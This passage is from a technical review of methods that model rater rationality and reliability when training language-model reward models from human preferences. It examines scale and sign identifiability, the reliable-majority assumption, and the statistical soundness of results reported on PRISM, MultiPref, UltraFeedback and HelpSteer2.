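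The ambiguity can be much larger when the raters have no pair in common. Suppose rater 1 compares only A with B, rater 2 compares only B with C, and each chooses the first answer 73% of the time. All three rows below fit these choices perfectly.

| Parameter of rater 1 | Parameter of rater 2 | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
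| 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

C is the worst answer in the first two rows and the best in the third. If rater 2 also judged A against B, the overlap would settle whether C is the worst or the best.

Sharing a pair is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose instead that rater 2 also compares A with C and chooses A 88% of the time. Rater 2's log-odds are then 2 for A over C and 1 for B over C, which implies log-odds of 1 for A over B. Rater 1 has the same log-odds on that pair, so the two raters must have the same parameter even though they judged no pair in common. This requires answers that appear in several comparisons, but in typical preference data each answer appears in only one.

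Language-model data also violate the first condition, because raters compare answers only within a prompt. This does little harm if the raters overlap, because the factor $a$ is still common to everyone and only the constant $b$ can differ between prompts, which doesn't affect any choice. The second condition matters more. MultiPref could satisfy it, since four raters judged every pair, but in PRISM people wrote their own prompts and normally judged answers that nobody else saw.

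The theorem also assumes we know each rater's choice probabilities exactly. A real rater usually judges a pair only once, so estimating these probabilities is like estimating a coin's bias from a single toss.

### What a shared reward network adds

A reward model lets us compare raters who have no answers, or even prompts, in common, because the same weights score all the answers. With a reward of the form $\theta^\top\phi$, enough varied comparisons from one rater determine the vector $\beta_j\theta$. If the vector is $(2, 1)$ for one rater and $(-4, -2)$ for another, the second rater has the opposite preferences to the first and is twice as consistent.

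This works only if the same weights apply to both sets of answers. When programmers judge code and other people judge poems, a large network may learn nearly separate rewards for code and poems. The comparisons could then determine the ratio between two programmers' parameters but not the ratio between a programmer's and a poetry rater's. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* accordingly treats weight sharing as an aid to optimisation and doesn't claim that it makes the parameters identifiable. But all its experiments use disjoint pairs, so its theorem doesn't cover them.

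TriTrust removes the scale ambiguity by dividing every rater's parameter by the largest one in absolute value. Parameters of 3, 1.5 and −1.5 become 1, 0.5 and −0.5, and the reward gaps become three times as large. A parameter of 0.5 therefore means "half as consistent as the most consistent rater", and it would fall if a more consistent rater joined. Under the theorem's conditions, the division leaves only the harmless constant and the sign undetermined.

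### The reliable majority

In TriTrust, the sign depends on how training begins. All rewards start at zero and all raters start with the same positive parameter, so the first step is an ordinary pooled fit, in which every rater pulls the reward towards their own choices. If reliable raters outnumber reversed ones, the reward starts to move in the right direction. Raters who agree with it gain weight, and the method begins to flip the choices of those who consistently disagree. The requirement that reliable raters outnumber reversed ones is called the reliable-majority condition, although they need not be a majority of all raters. Two reliable raters, one reversed rater and seven who choose at random would satisfy it.

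The researchers tested this on simulated preferences, where they knew the true reward. Each of four raters judged 256 pairs from a separate set of items, and the method had to learn 16 reward weights. Reliable raters had a true parameter of 1, reversed raters −1 and random raters 0. The researchers counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward, and ran each case with 200 random seeds.

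| Raters | Correct, rewards start at zero | Correct, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With one reliable rater and three reversed ones, the method confidently learns the opposite of the true reward and treats the reliable rater as the reversed one. More data wouldn't help, because the opposite reward with one reversed rater fits the data as well as the true reward with three.

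*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* attributes the poor results in the last column to the arbitrary direction of a random reward. Raters who happen to agree with that direction gain weight, and training locks it in. But an arbitrary direction should be right about half the time, and 18% and 36% are well below that.

A likelier cause is the size of the first training step. The raters' parameters start at 0.01, and dividing by the largest parameter multiplies their gradient by 100. With a typical initial gap of 1.4, as in the large random start, the published settings imply a first step of roughly −0.04 for a rater whose choices are unrelated to the initial reward. This would make the parameter negative. The same would usually happen to reliable raters, because the random reward is overconfident and has little to do with the truth. Training would then begin by treating everyone's choices as reversed,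 so a reliable majority would pull the reward the wrong way and a reversed majority the right way. With a typical gap of 0.5, the first step is only about −0.007, and the parameters stay positive. This fits the researchers' finding that at least 92% of runs with a reliable majority were correct for initial gaps up to 0.5, but that this share collapsed at 1.4.

If this is right, the failure is easy to repair. A developer could fit the model from any starting point, add up the raters' estimated parameters, and reverse all the signs if the sum is negative. This applies the majority rule directly, without relying on the first few steps of training. But this repair would come too late if a policy had already trained on the reversed reward and determined which behaviour raters saw next.

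The researchers tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and reversed raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method was correct in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones. It performed near chance when the numbers were equal, and it usually learned the reversed reward when there were more reversed raters than reliable ones.

Comparing the number of reliable and reversed raters works here because every rater judged the same number of pairs and both groups were equally consistent. When choices are pooled, a strongly reversed minority can outweigh a reliable majority on pairs with a small reward gap. A reversed rater who judges many more pairs than the others could also change the result.

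The method worked well with milder forms of unreliability. It was still correct on every seed when the reversed rater's parameter was only −0.25. For an otherwise reliable rater who reversed a random half of their choices, it estimated a parameter near zero, as expected, since those choices provide no information about the reward. For one who reversed a quarter of them, the estimate was slightly positive.

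TriTrust also did well in simulated control tasks with three reliable raters and one who reversed their choices. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward always succeeded, and the pooled method almost never did. On a running task, TriTrust scored about 800, while the best rival method reached 570. However, the rival methods weren't designed for reversed raters, and TriTrust's advantage was smaller when the fourth rater chose at random instead. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random raters with a reversed one raised its score from 263 to 533, because TriTrust can learn from consistently reversed choices.

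For language models, these experiments mainly show that the method can find reversed raters when the rest of the model is correct. Real contractors rarely pick the worse answer on purpose, so a reliable majority seems a reasonable assumption on questions they can judge. That assumption is less safe when an answer contains a subtle mistake, since most raters might prefer that answer. The rule would also give a negative parameter to someone who wants the opposite of what most raters want.

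### Fixing the effect of one feature

Liu and colleagues remove the scale and sign ambiguities without relying on a majority. Their formula for rationality, $\beta_\gamma(u) = \psi_0(u) + \gamma^\top\psi(u)$, fixes the coefficient of the known feature $\psi_0$ at 1. We therefore can't double the reward and halve $\beta$ for every rater, because that would change the coefficient to one half. Nor can we reverse the signs of both the reward and $\beta$, because that would change it to −1.

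$\psi_0$ must be nonzero somewhere, which they say is enough, but it must also differ from the other features. If $\psi_0$ repeated a single feature $\psi$, the rationality would be $(1+\gamma)\psi$, and doubling the reward while halving $1+\gamma$ would change nothing. Their later assumption that the information matrix $\tilde I$ is positive definite rules out this case.

Fixing the coefficient at 1 sets the scale of the reward, but it also assumes that the feature makes people more rational. Suppose the feature's true coefficient is $c$ when the reward is measured on its true scale. The model can then fit the data perfectly by multiplying the true reward by $c$ and dividing all the rationality parameters by $c$. This only changes the reward's scale if $c$ is positive, but it reverses the learned reward if $c$ is negative.

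This can happen even when every rater is reliable. Suppose $\psi_0$ is 1 for people who have used a language model and 0 for everyone else, $\beta = \psi_0 + \gamma$, and the true reward gap is 1. With unlimited data, the best fit is as follows.

| True rationality, experienced users | True rationality, others | Fitted reward gap | Fitted rationality, experienced users | Fitted rationality, others |
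|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 101 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 | −0.01 | −99 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

In the last row, experienced users are somewhat less consistent than the others but still tend to choose the better answer. The fitted model treats all the raters as reversed and gives the worse answer the higher reward. Because the fit is perfect, the developer couldn't detect this error from the choice data.

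If experience makes no difference, no finite parameters fit perfectly. The model can get ever closer to a perfect fit by shrinking the reward towards zero and increasing the size of $\gamma$ without limit, and it can do this with either sign of the reward. Sampling noise then determines whether the learned sign is correct. In practice, limiting the parameters or stopping training early would prevent values as extreme as 100, but wouldn't show which sign is correct.

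A better choice is to attach the coefficient of 1 to a constant, so that $\beta = 1 + \gamma\psi$, where $\psi$ marks the experienced users. The method then assumes only that people without experience tend to choose the better answer. Under this assumption, the fitted gap would be 1 in all four rows. Developers should therefore give the known coefficient to a group of raters they have reason to trust, rather than to a characteristic whose effect they are trying to learn.

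For PRISM, Liu and colleagues set $\psi_0$ to the first background feature, which the main text doesn't name. The features include categories of age, education, religion and employment. Unless one of the features is a constant, a rater who belongs to the reference group on every characteristic has a rationality of exactly zero, whatever choices they make.

The normalisation also affects what the other coefficients mean. For example, the estimated coefficient for people aged 55 to 64 is 0.283, with a 95% interval from 0.277 to 0.289. This is the effect of being in that age group relative to the effect of the fixed feature. If the fixed feature actually lowers rationality, the positive sign is wrong, and the narrow interval doesn't reflect this error because it is calculated with the fixed coefficient set to 1. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete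 Choice Analysis*, found that arbitrary normalisation decisions changed the reported parameters in data from two choice experiments, and warned that this can mislead researchers. Liu and colleagues cite that paper as empirical support for their kind of model.

### Is it scale or taste?

So far we have assumed that all raters share one reward. Economists who study consumer choice have argued about whether differences in scale (scale heterogeneity) can be separated from differences in taste (coefficient heterogeneity) when people may differ in both. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, describe a growing interest in accounting for differences in scale. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, raised the difficulty of separating these from differences in taste.

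Suppose that answers differ only in correctness and brevity, and that rater $j$ gives these features weights $\theta_j$. The rater's choice probabilities depend only on the product $w_j = \beta_j\theta_j$, so even unlimited choices would determine only $w_j$. Three raters might have the following products.

| Rater | Correctness | Brevity | Correctness relative to brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
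| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The choices fit two different descriptions of rater 2 and two of rater 3. Rater 2 could be twice as consistent as rater 1, or equally consistent but care twice as much about both features. Rater 3 could be as consistent as rater 1 but care twice as much about correctness, or be twice as consistent but care half as much about brevity.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, examine this using the mixed logit model, which lets weights vary between people and correlate with one another. If some people are more consistent than others, their weights all tend to be larger, and the model can represent this as correlation between weights. But weights can also be correlated because people who care about one feature tend to care about another. The generalised multinomial logit model, which Liu and colleagues' formula comes from,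 is a restricted version of mixed logit. Hess and Train conclude that scale can't be identified separately from other sources of variation, and that the many published claims to have estimated scale heterogeneity are therefore incorrect.

Choices still contain information about taste. The ratio in the last column of the table doesn't depend on rationality, $\beta_j$, because it multiplies both weights and cancels. Given enough comparisons from each person, we could therefore learn that rater 3 makes a different trade-off from raters 1 and 2, but not whether rater 3 is more consistent.

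Latent-rationality models avoid the difficulty by assuming that $\theta_j$ is the same for everybody. The products $w_j$ must then all be multiples of one vector, as they are for raters 1 and 2, and differences in their length represent differences in rationality. The data can contradict this assumption, because no shared reward fits both rater 1 and rater 3 exactly, and a developer with enough comparisons from each could detect the misfit. With a few dozen comparisons per person and thousands of features, as in PRISM, the test would have little power. A developer who fits only the shared-reward model may therefore mistake a difference in taste for a difference in rationality. For example, the age coefficient above could also arise if people aged 55 to 64 had tastes closer to those of the average participant.

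### Any goal fits any behaviour

The scaled model allows raters only one kind of irrationality, represented by a number that multiplies the reward gap. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we could learn from behaviour without such a restriction. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi$ and tries to find a pair $(R, p)$ with $p(R) = \pi$.

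Their first theorem is that for any behaviour $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. This remains true even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help identify the reward.

Suppose a rater always chooses the shorter of two answers. At least three explanations predict every choice correctly. The most natural is that the rater likes short answers and chooses well. The rater may also like long answers but always choose the one they like less, or have no preference and choose the shorter answer out of habit.

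We would normally reject the strange explanations because they seem more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work if we measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They give three pairs that are about as simple as any pair compatible with the behaviour:

- a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything
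- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the rewards of the previous pair made negative

The argument is that any program for a planner and a reward can also generate the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of these three pairs adds only a few lines to that shortest program. A realistic account of human goals and biases would have to include far more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the realistic account more complex than the three pairs, but they present this as a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming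 language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

The sign ambiguity generalises to any planner $p$. For each one, there is a planner $-p$ that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$. Then $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and its program is longer by only a couple of minus signs. We therefore can't use a preference for simple explanations to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

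Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they show their cards. She may want to win money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These goals are opposites, but calling is sensible under both.

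The theorem still applies if an observer learns more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards, or by asking her, because what she says is also behaviour. To use her answer as evidence about her goals, we have to assume that she is at least roughly honest and understands herself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as a mistake and can't be deduced from observation alone. They note that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, and infer that people must already share such assumptions.

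An AI system that acts without any such assumption can incur a large loss. Whatever policy it follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, including ones that nobody would seriously attribute to a person.

In practice, developers avoid the theorem by assuming that raters follow the logistic formula. This excludes the planner that ignores the reward, except as a rater with a parameter of zero. It also means that a rater should become more consistent as the reward gap grows, which can be checked against the data. But the formula with signed parameters still allows every planner to be replaced by its negative, so the developer needs another assumption to fix the sign, such as a reliable majority or a group of raters whose parameter is known to be positive. Allowing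 only positive parameters also works, as long as no rater is reversed.

Assuming that most raters are reliable prevents the scaled model from detecting mistakes that most of them make in the same way. Suppose that nearly all raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one because they can't check the facts. Their choices could mean that they want correct answers but judge them badly, or that they want confident answers and judge them well. The model always favours the second explanation and assigns a low or negative rationality parameter to the few raters who noticed the mistake.

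## What have these models achieved on real human feedback?

Studies with real raters can't compare the learned reward with the true one, as simulations can, because nobody knows the true reward or how careful each rater was. The four studies below instead evaluate their methods using raters' own held-out scores, a second reward model, or a language model acting as judge. They also differ in who supplied the labels and in how the researchers knew which labels came from the same rater.

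| Study | Data | Labels | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | PRISM | Human | 38 background features |
| Raj | PRISM | Human | An identifier for each participant |
| Cao and colleagues, main results | Based on UltraFeedback | Automatic | None |
| Cao and colleagues, further test | MultiPref | Human | An identifier for each of 227 raters |
| Cao and colleagues, check of their theorem | Copies of UltraFeedback | Automatic, with injected errors | Known by construction |
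| Huang and colleagues | MultiPref | Human | An identifier for each of 227 raters |
| Huang and colleagues | HelpSteer2 | Human | Only the order in which the labels are listed |

### Who looks rational in PRISM?

Liu and colleagues converted participants' scores from the opening turn of each PRISM conversation into 42,306 pairs of replies, treating the higher-scoring reply in each pair as the preferred one. They trained on 80% of the pairs and used the rest to choose settings such as the learning rate. They represented each reply with 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022.

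The rationality coefficients they report include the following.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 to 64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the US | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

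At a reward gap of 1, fluent English changes the chance of choosing the better reply by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the logistic function never changes by more than a quarter of the change in its input. Being aged 55 to 64 changes that chance by up to 7 points. Liu and colleagues interpret the coefficient for English as evidence that language proficiency makes judgements more reliable, but even if they are right about the direction, the effect is too small to matter.

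The intervals are also much too narrow because they treat the 42,306 pairs as independent. Each participant contributed about 28 pairs on average, and many of those come from the same few scores. For example, a participant who gives four replies different scores produces six pairs. Six independent choices could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are possible here because the scores rank the replies.

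The participants are themselves a sample, so even unlimited choices from each of them would leave some uncertainty about people in general. Suppose we split all of PRISM into two groups of 750 people. We could know the difference in their average rationality to within 0.006 only if the standard deviation of rationality within each group were about 0.06 or less. Real age groups are smaller, so the standard deviation would have to be even lower. People of the same age are unlikely to vary so little when the estimated difference between age groups is 0.283.

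The intervals look too narrow even for independent pairs. For a yes-or-no feature such as an age group, a comparison contributes information only if the rater belongs to the group. The amount is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of a choice and $\Delta$ is the reward gap. An interval of ±0.006 from 42,306 comparisons requires an average contribution of at least 2.5. Since $p(1-p)$ can't exceed one quarter, the root-mean-square gap would have to exceed 3 if every participant were aged 55 to 64, and about 7 if one in five were. The four rewards that Liu and colleagues print for example answers lie between −0.1 and 1.5. The intervals are wrong unless the rewards for replies in PRISM were much further apart than these.

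### Care or common taste?

A wider interval would still leave open what the coefficient means. A model with one shared reward can mistake a difference in taste for a difference in rationality, and we can work out roughly how. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the shared reward and $w_j$ the weights that rater $j$ really uses. If reward gaps are small and the features vary independently and by the same amount, the best-fitting rationality is about

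$$\beta_j \approx \frac{w_j^\top\theta}{\theta^\top\theta} .$$

Suppose the shared reward gives correctness a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0. A careful rater who gives correctness 0.5 and brevity 0.87 has equally strong preferences overall, but the formula assigns them a rationality of 0.5. A rater who cares only about correctness and is half as consistent also gets 0.5.

The coefficient for people aged 55 to 64 could therefore reflect either how carefully they chose or what they preferred. It could also reflect what they asked, because participants wrote their own prompts. If older participants asked questions that drew more clearly different replies from the models, and the reward model missed part of that difference, their choices would look more consistent.

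Testing whether modelling rationality helped would mean comparing the result with a reward model trained on the same pairs with everyone's rationality set to 1. Liu and colleagues report no such comparison on PRISM in the paper or its supplement.

### Choosing answers by their lower limit

One demonstration tested the usefulness of the confidence intervals by comparing two older chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. An answer won only if the interval for the reward gap excluded zero. Counting ties as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.373%, which works out to only six more wins than losses.

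One of the ties is between two film reviews, which the reward model scored 0.494 and 0.472 even though Dolly's has Will Smith playing James Cameron, the film's producer. In the other printed example, Zephyr's recipe for a Bloody Mary with tequila instead of vodka beats a Dolly answer that drifts into unrelated messages about a custom order. Liu and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method and make no claim about which chatbot is better.

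The more substantial experiment tested the cautious form of best-of-N selection described earlier. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 128 answers to each of the 805 prompts, and another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the answers that each rule picked. Liu and colleagues compared the rules using five values of $N$ and four versions of best-of-N, three of which add a penalty or bonus to the reward. The cautious rule did better in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The table shows results for the plain version and one that penalises answers far from what the model would usually write, as measured by Wasserstein distance.

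| Answers to choose from | Plain, highest estimate | Plain, highest lower limit | With distance penalty, highest estimate | With distance penalty, highest lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 387.2 | 386.0 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 358.8 | 364.2 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 359.9 | 371.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 352.9 | 355.4 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 342.5 | 345.9 |

Caution raised the plain version's score by 0.7% to 2.2%. All 20 comparisons use the same prompts and draw on the same answers, so they are far from 20 independent successes. The results also have no error bars.

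More worryingly, the score in the table falls by about 50 points when the pool grows from 40 answers to 128, under both the cautious rule and the ordinary one. A larger pool should lead to a better pick if the reward is trustworthy, but it is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates, and the lower limit hardly protects against this. The distance penalty adds between 64 and 134 points, many times what the cautious rule adds.

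Both rules in this experiment used the same reward, learned with a model that included rationality, so the result does not show whether modelling rationality improved that reward. A pooled reward model also has confidence intervals, and using them might have helped just as much.

### Better predictions, same ranking

Raj used PRISM's rater identifiers instead of background features. His method, PEBS, first trains an ordinary pooled reward model, here a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 26,876 pairs. It then fits a separate line for each participant, as described earlier. This step reduced the typical error in predicting unseen scores by 8.58%.

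That figure comes from splitting each participant's scores at random, so scores from the same conversation could be used both to fit the line and to test it. The improvement is smaller when the test is closer to real use.

| Scores held out | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 8.58% |
| The latest fifth | 7.55% |
| Whole conversations | 5.88% |

P-GenRM, a competing method that groups people around learned prototypes, achieved 8.13% on the last of these tests, but it needs extra computation for each new request.

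PEBS also needs at least five scores from each rater to beat a single line for all raters, and with three it does worse. A separate, unadjusted line for each rater needs about 20 scores to do as well as the single line. PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of participants. Raj recommends checking whether these participants come disproportionately from minorities, because the method pulls unusual raters towards the average.

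Most of the gain comes from the offsets, which account for some people giving higher scores than others. Raj found that this part of the gain remains when the rewards are shuffled so that they carry no information about the replies. Only the gain from the slopes, about one percentage point, depends on a working reward model.

The correction doesn't change which of two replies the model ranks higher, as long as the fitted slope is positive. The reward model's ranking therefore matched the rater's choice on 68.34% of pairs both before and after the correction, and best-of-N selection would return the same answers. Raj proves in advance that a positive slope preserves the ranking, and checks whether the fitted slopes are positive. One of the 1,394 participants had a slightly negative slope, which did not change the measured accuracy.

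The correction can still change how confident the predictions are. The average Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%, while the loss on a typical pair hardly changed, so a few pairs account for the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to participants with unusual offsets. But an offset cancels when the same person judges both replies, so the improvement must come from the slopes.

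Two further experiments look more impressive. In the first, Raj relabelled the preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from participants not used in training rose by 8.81 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.90 for a Mistral model. The gain must come from replacing people's choices with the reward model's, not from the correction for raters. The correction never changes which of two replies has the higher reward, so relabelling with the uncorrected reward would have produced the same labels.

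In the second experiment, he trained a policy with PPO. Training collapsed with the uncorrected reward once the KL divergence from the starting model reached 1, but remained stable with the corrected reward. This comes closer to what we want to know, but multiplying the reward by a slope also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. A fair test would therefore include a version that rescales the reward by the same factor for everyone.

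Results on other datasets were mixed. PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful answers were, but by only 1.21% on a dataset of ratings grouped by author. On MultiPref, whose raters choose between answers on a five-point scale, the gain was 0.47%, although a formula had predicted 17.96%. The same formula had predicted the gain on several other datasets to within 0.2 percentage points.

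### Two studies of the same people

The two PRISM studies seem to contradict each other. Liu and colleagues found that several background features predict rationality, with intervals that exclude zero. Raj found only a weak link between gender and raters' offsets, and none with their slopes.

Part of the explanation is that slope and rationality are different quantities. Write $\alpha_j$ for a rater's slope and $\tau_j$ for the standard deviation of the random part of their scores. If that random part is normally distributed and independent between replies, the chance that the better reply gets the higher score is

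$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha_j\,\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau_j}\right) \approx \sigma\!\left(1.2\,\frac{\alpha_j}{\tau_j}\,\Delta\right).$$

The rationality parameter is therefore about 1.2 times the slope divided by the noise. A rater with a slope of 20 and noise of 25 points has the same rationality as one with a slope of 10 and noise of 12.5, because the second rater uses half as much of the slider. Age could predict rationality through the noise even if it were unrelated to the slope. Raj tested slopes and offsets but not the noise, so his result doesn't rule this out.

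The other part of the explanation is that Raj has one observation per rater (1,394 in total), while Liu and colleagues have one per pair (42,306). Treating each pair as if it came from a new person makes a difference between groups look far more certain than it is. With 1,394 raters, a test would probably have detected a difference between two groups that explained as little as 1% of the variation in slopes, so any effect that Raj missed is likely to be small.

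### Gains without any raters

The experiments with RE-PO and with RGPO, the method of Huang and colleagues, also train a language model. Both measure success mainly on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges each answer against a reference answer. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. With 805 prompts, a win rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

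Cao and colleagues' main result is that Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate rose from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5% with the RE-PO version of DPO. They combined RE-PO with four training losses and two models, and it beat the standard loss on both win rates in every case. It also beat label smoothing, a simpler remedy that treats every label as slightly uncertain, in 13 of 16 comparisons.

We can't learn anything from these results about differences between people, because the preference data are built on UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback, and don't record who or what gave each label. Cao and colleagues therefore treat all the labels as the work of one imaginary rater. They point out that a mixture of two raters with different reliabilities behaves like a single rater with the average reliability, which is true when we don't know who gave each label. But the advantage of modelling raters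 separately comes from knowing who gave each label. If one rater has a reliability of 0.95 and another 0.65, we should not treat all their labels as 80% reliable.

When all labels share one reliability, RE-PO becomes a loss giving less weight to labels that are improbable under the model. This helped because some of those labels are wrong. In one pair, the answer was supposed to be only a category number. The preferred answer gives the right number, then invents and solves a series of further problems, several incorrectly, while the rejected one stops after a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

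The size of the gain depends heavily on the settings. Here is the length-controlled win rate of the same Mistral model with different starting values for the reliability.

| Starting reliability | Win rate | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30.9% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 35.5% | 7.0 |
| 0.75 | 31.1% | 2.6 |
| 0.55 | 31.4% | 2.9 |

Every setting beats DPO, but a gain of 2 to 3 points is more typical than 7. The three other values give almost the same result, so the larger gain at 0.9 may be partly luck. Cao and colleagues compared the settings on the same benchmark that provides their headline figure, and a setting that does well on a benchmark by luck will usually do less well elsewhere.

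They also checked whether RE-PO estimates rater reliability correctly when the true value is known. They made copies of UltraFeedback, injected errors at various rates, and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates followed the true values closely for one simulated rater and for two. The injected errors seem to have been random reversals, which are the kind of mistake RE-PO assumes. If so, the test confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

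### Real raters on MultiPref

MultiPref is a fairer test, with 227 human raters who averaged about 180 judgements each. Both RE-PO and RGPO use its rater identifiers to estimate each rater's reliability. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO alone and for DPO with the reliability method.

| Study | Model | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, with reliability | Raw, DPO | Raw, with reliability |
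|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% | 26.4% | 28.8% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% | 49.7% | 51.2% |

The two studies of Llama-3-8B start from almost the same DPO results, and both find an improvement. Cao and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a different language model as judge and found gains of about the same size, so the improvement is probably real, at least as measured by language-model judges.

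It's less clear that telling raters apart produced the gain. On MultiPref, Cao and colleagues compare RE-PO only with plain DPO, and report length-controlled gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points for two models. On the data without rater identities, RE-PO gained 7.0 and 3.3 points over DPO with the same models. Since RE-PO does about as well without rater identities, much of its benefit on MultiPref may also come from discounting surprising labels, whoever gave them. Running it on MultiPref with a single reliability for all 227 raters would settle this.

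Huang and colleagues tested separately the two parts of their method, which are labels inferred from raters' reliabilities and lower weights for contested pairs. The inferred labels mattered most. For Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, the length-controlled rate rose from 35.6% to 37.5% with the labels alone, 35.8% with the weights alone, and 38.3% with both. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the weights alone did slightly worse than plain DPO.

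But the new labels also changed which pairs the model was trained on. The baseline, which counts votes equally, produces a tie on 12% of MultiPref pairs, and RGPO produces one on 29%. Both drop ties before training, which left about 9,200 pairs for the baseline and about 7,400 for RGPO. The improvement might come from leaving out contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing anything about individual raters.

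Huang and colleagues considered this and tried dropping the pairs on which raters reported the least confidence, which gave a length-controlled rate of 36.1%, below RGPO's 38.3%. The comparison is useful, but a rater can be confident about a pair that splits the vote. A closer comparison would drop the roughly 1,750 pairs with the narrowest votes and keep the ordinary majority label for the rest.

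### Six positions in a list

HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treat the first label listed for each pair as one rater's, the second as another's, and so on up to six. They call each position a proxy for a rater and don't claim that it identifies a person. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.479 to 0.699 across positions, which they take as evidence that the positions capture real differences in behaviour.

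Another possible explanation is that the later positions contain harder pairs. The number of raters per answer varied in HelpSteer2, so not every pair fills every position. If the later positions were filled mostly for pairs on which the first few raters disagreed, anyone in those positions would look less reliable.

RGPO's biggest gains are on HelpSteer2 when it is added to SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. Training Llama-3-8B on this dataset with SimPO alone cut its raw win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised the rate to 25.6%, still lower than before this training. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 36.9% before training, 6.1% with SimPO and 26.1% with RGPO added. Preventing part of the drop is useful, but a developer would do better here not to train on the data or to choose another loss function.

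RGPO improved 32 of 36 results across both datasets, three losses, two models and three win rates. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the results as statistically significant. Chance would produce one or two significant results, although the results aren't independent. Ten of the 15 involve SimPO. With DPO and IPO, the gains are mostly 0.5 to 3 points, and four results got slightly worse.

### One group of raters, two reliability scores

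RE-PO and RGPO assign very different reliabilities to the raters of MultiPref. In RE-PO, most raters are close to 1, with a tail of lower values. In RGPO, the average is 0.646 and most raters fall between 0.5 and 0.8.

The reason is that the two scores measure different things. RGPO averages a rater's chance of giving the right label over three kinds of pair: those where the first answer is better, those where the second is better, and ties. Someone who is always right when one answer is better but never reports a tie would score 0.67. RE-PO has no ties, and its Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will split on close pairs, so picking the less popular answer in such a pair lowers a rater's score very little.

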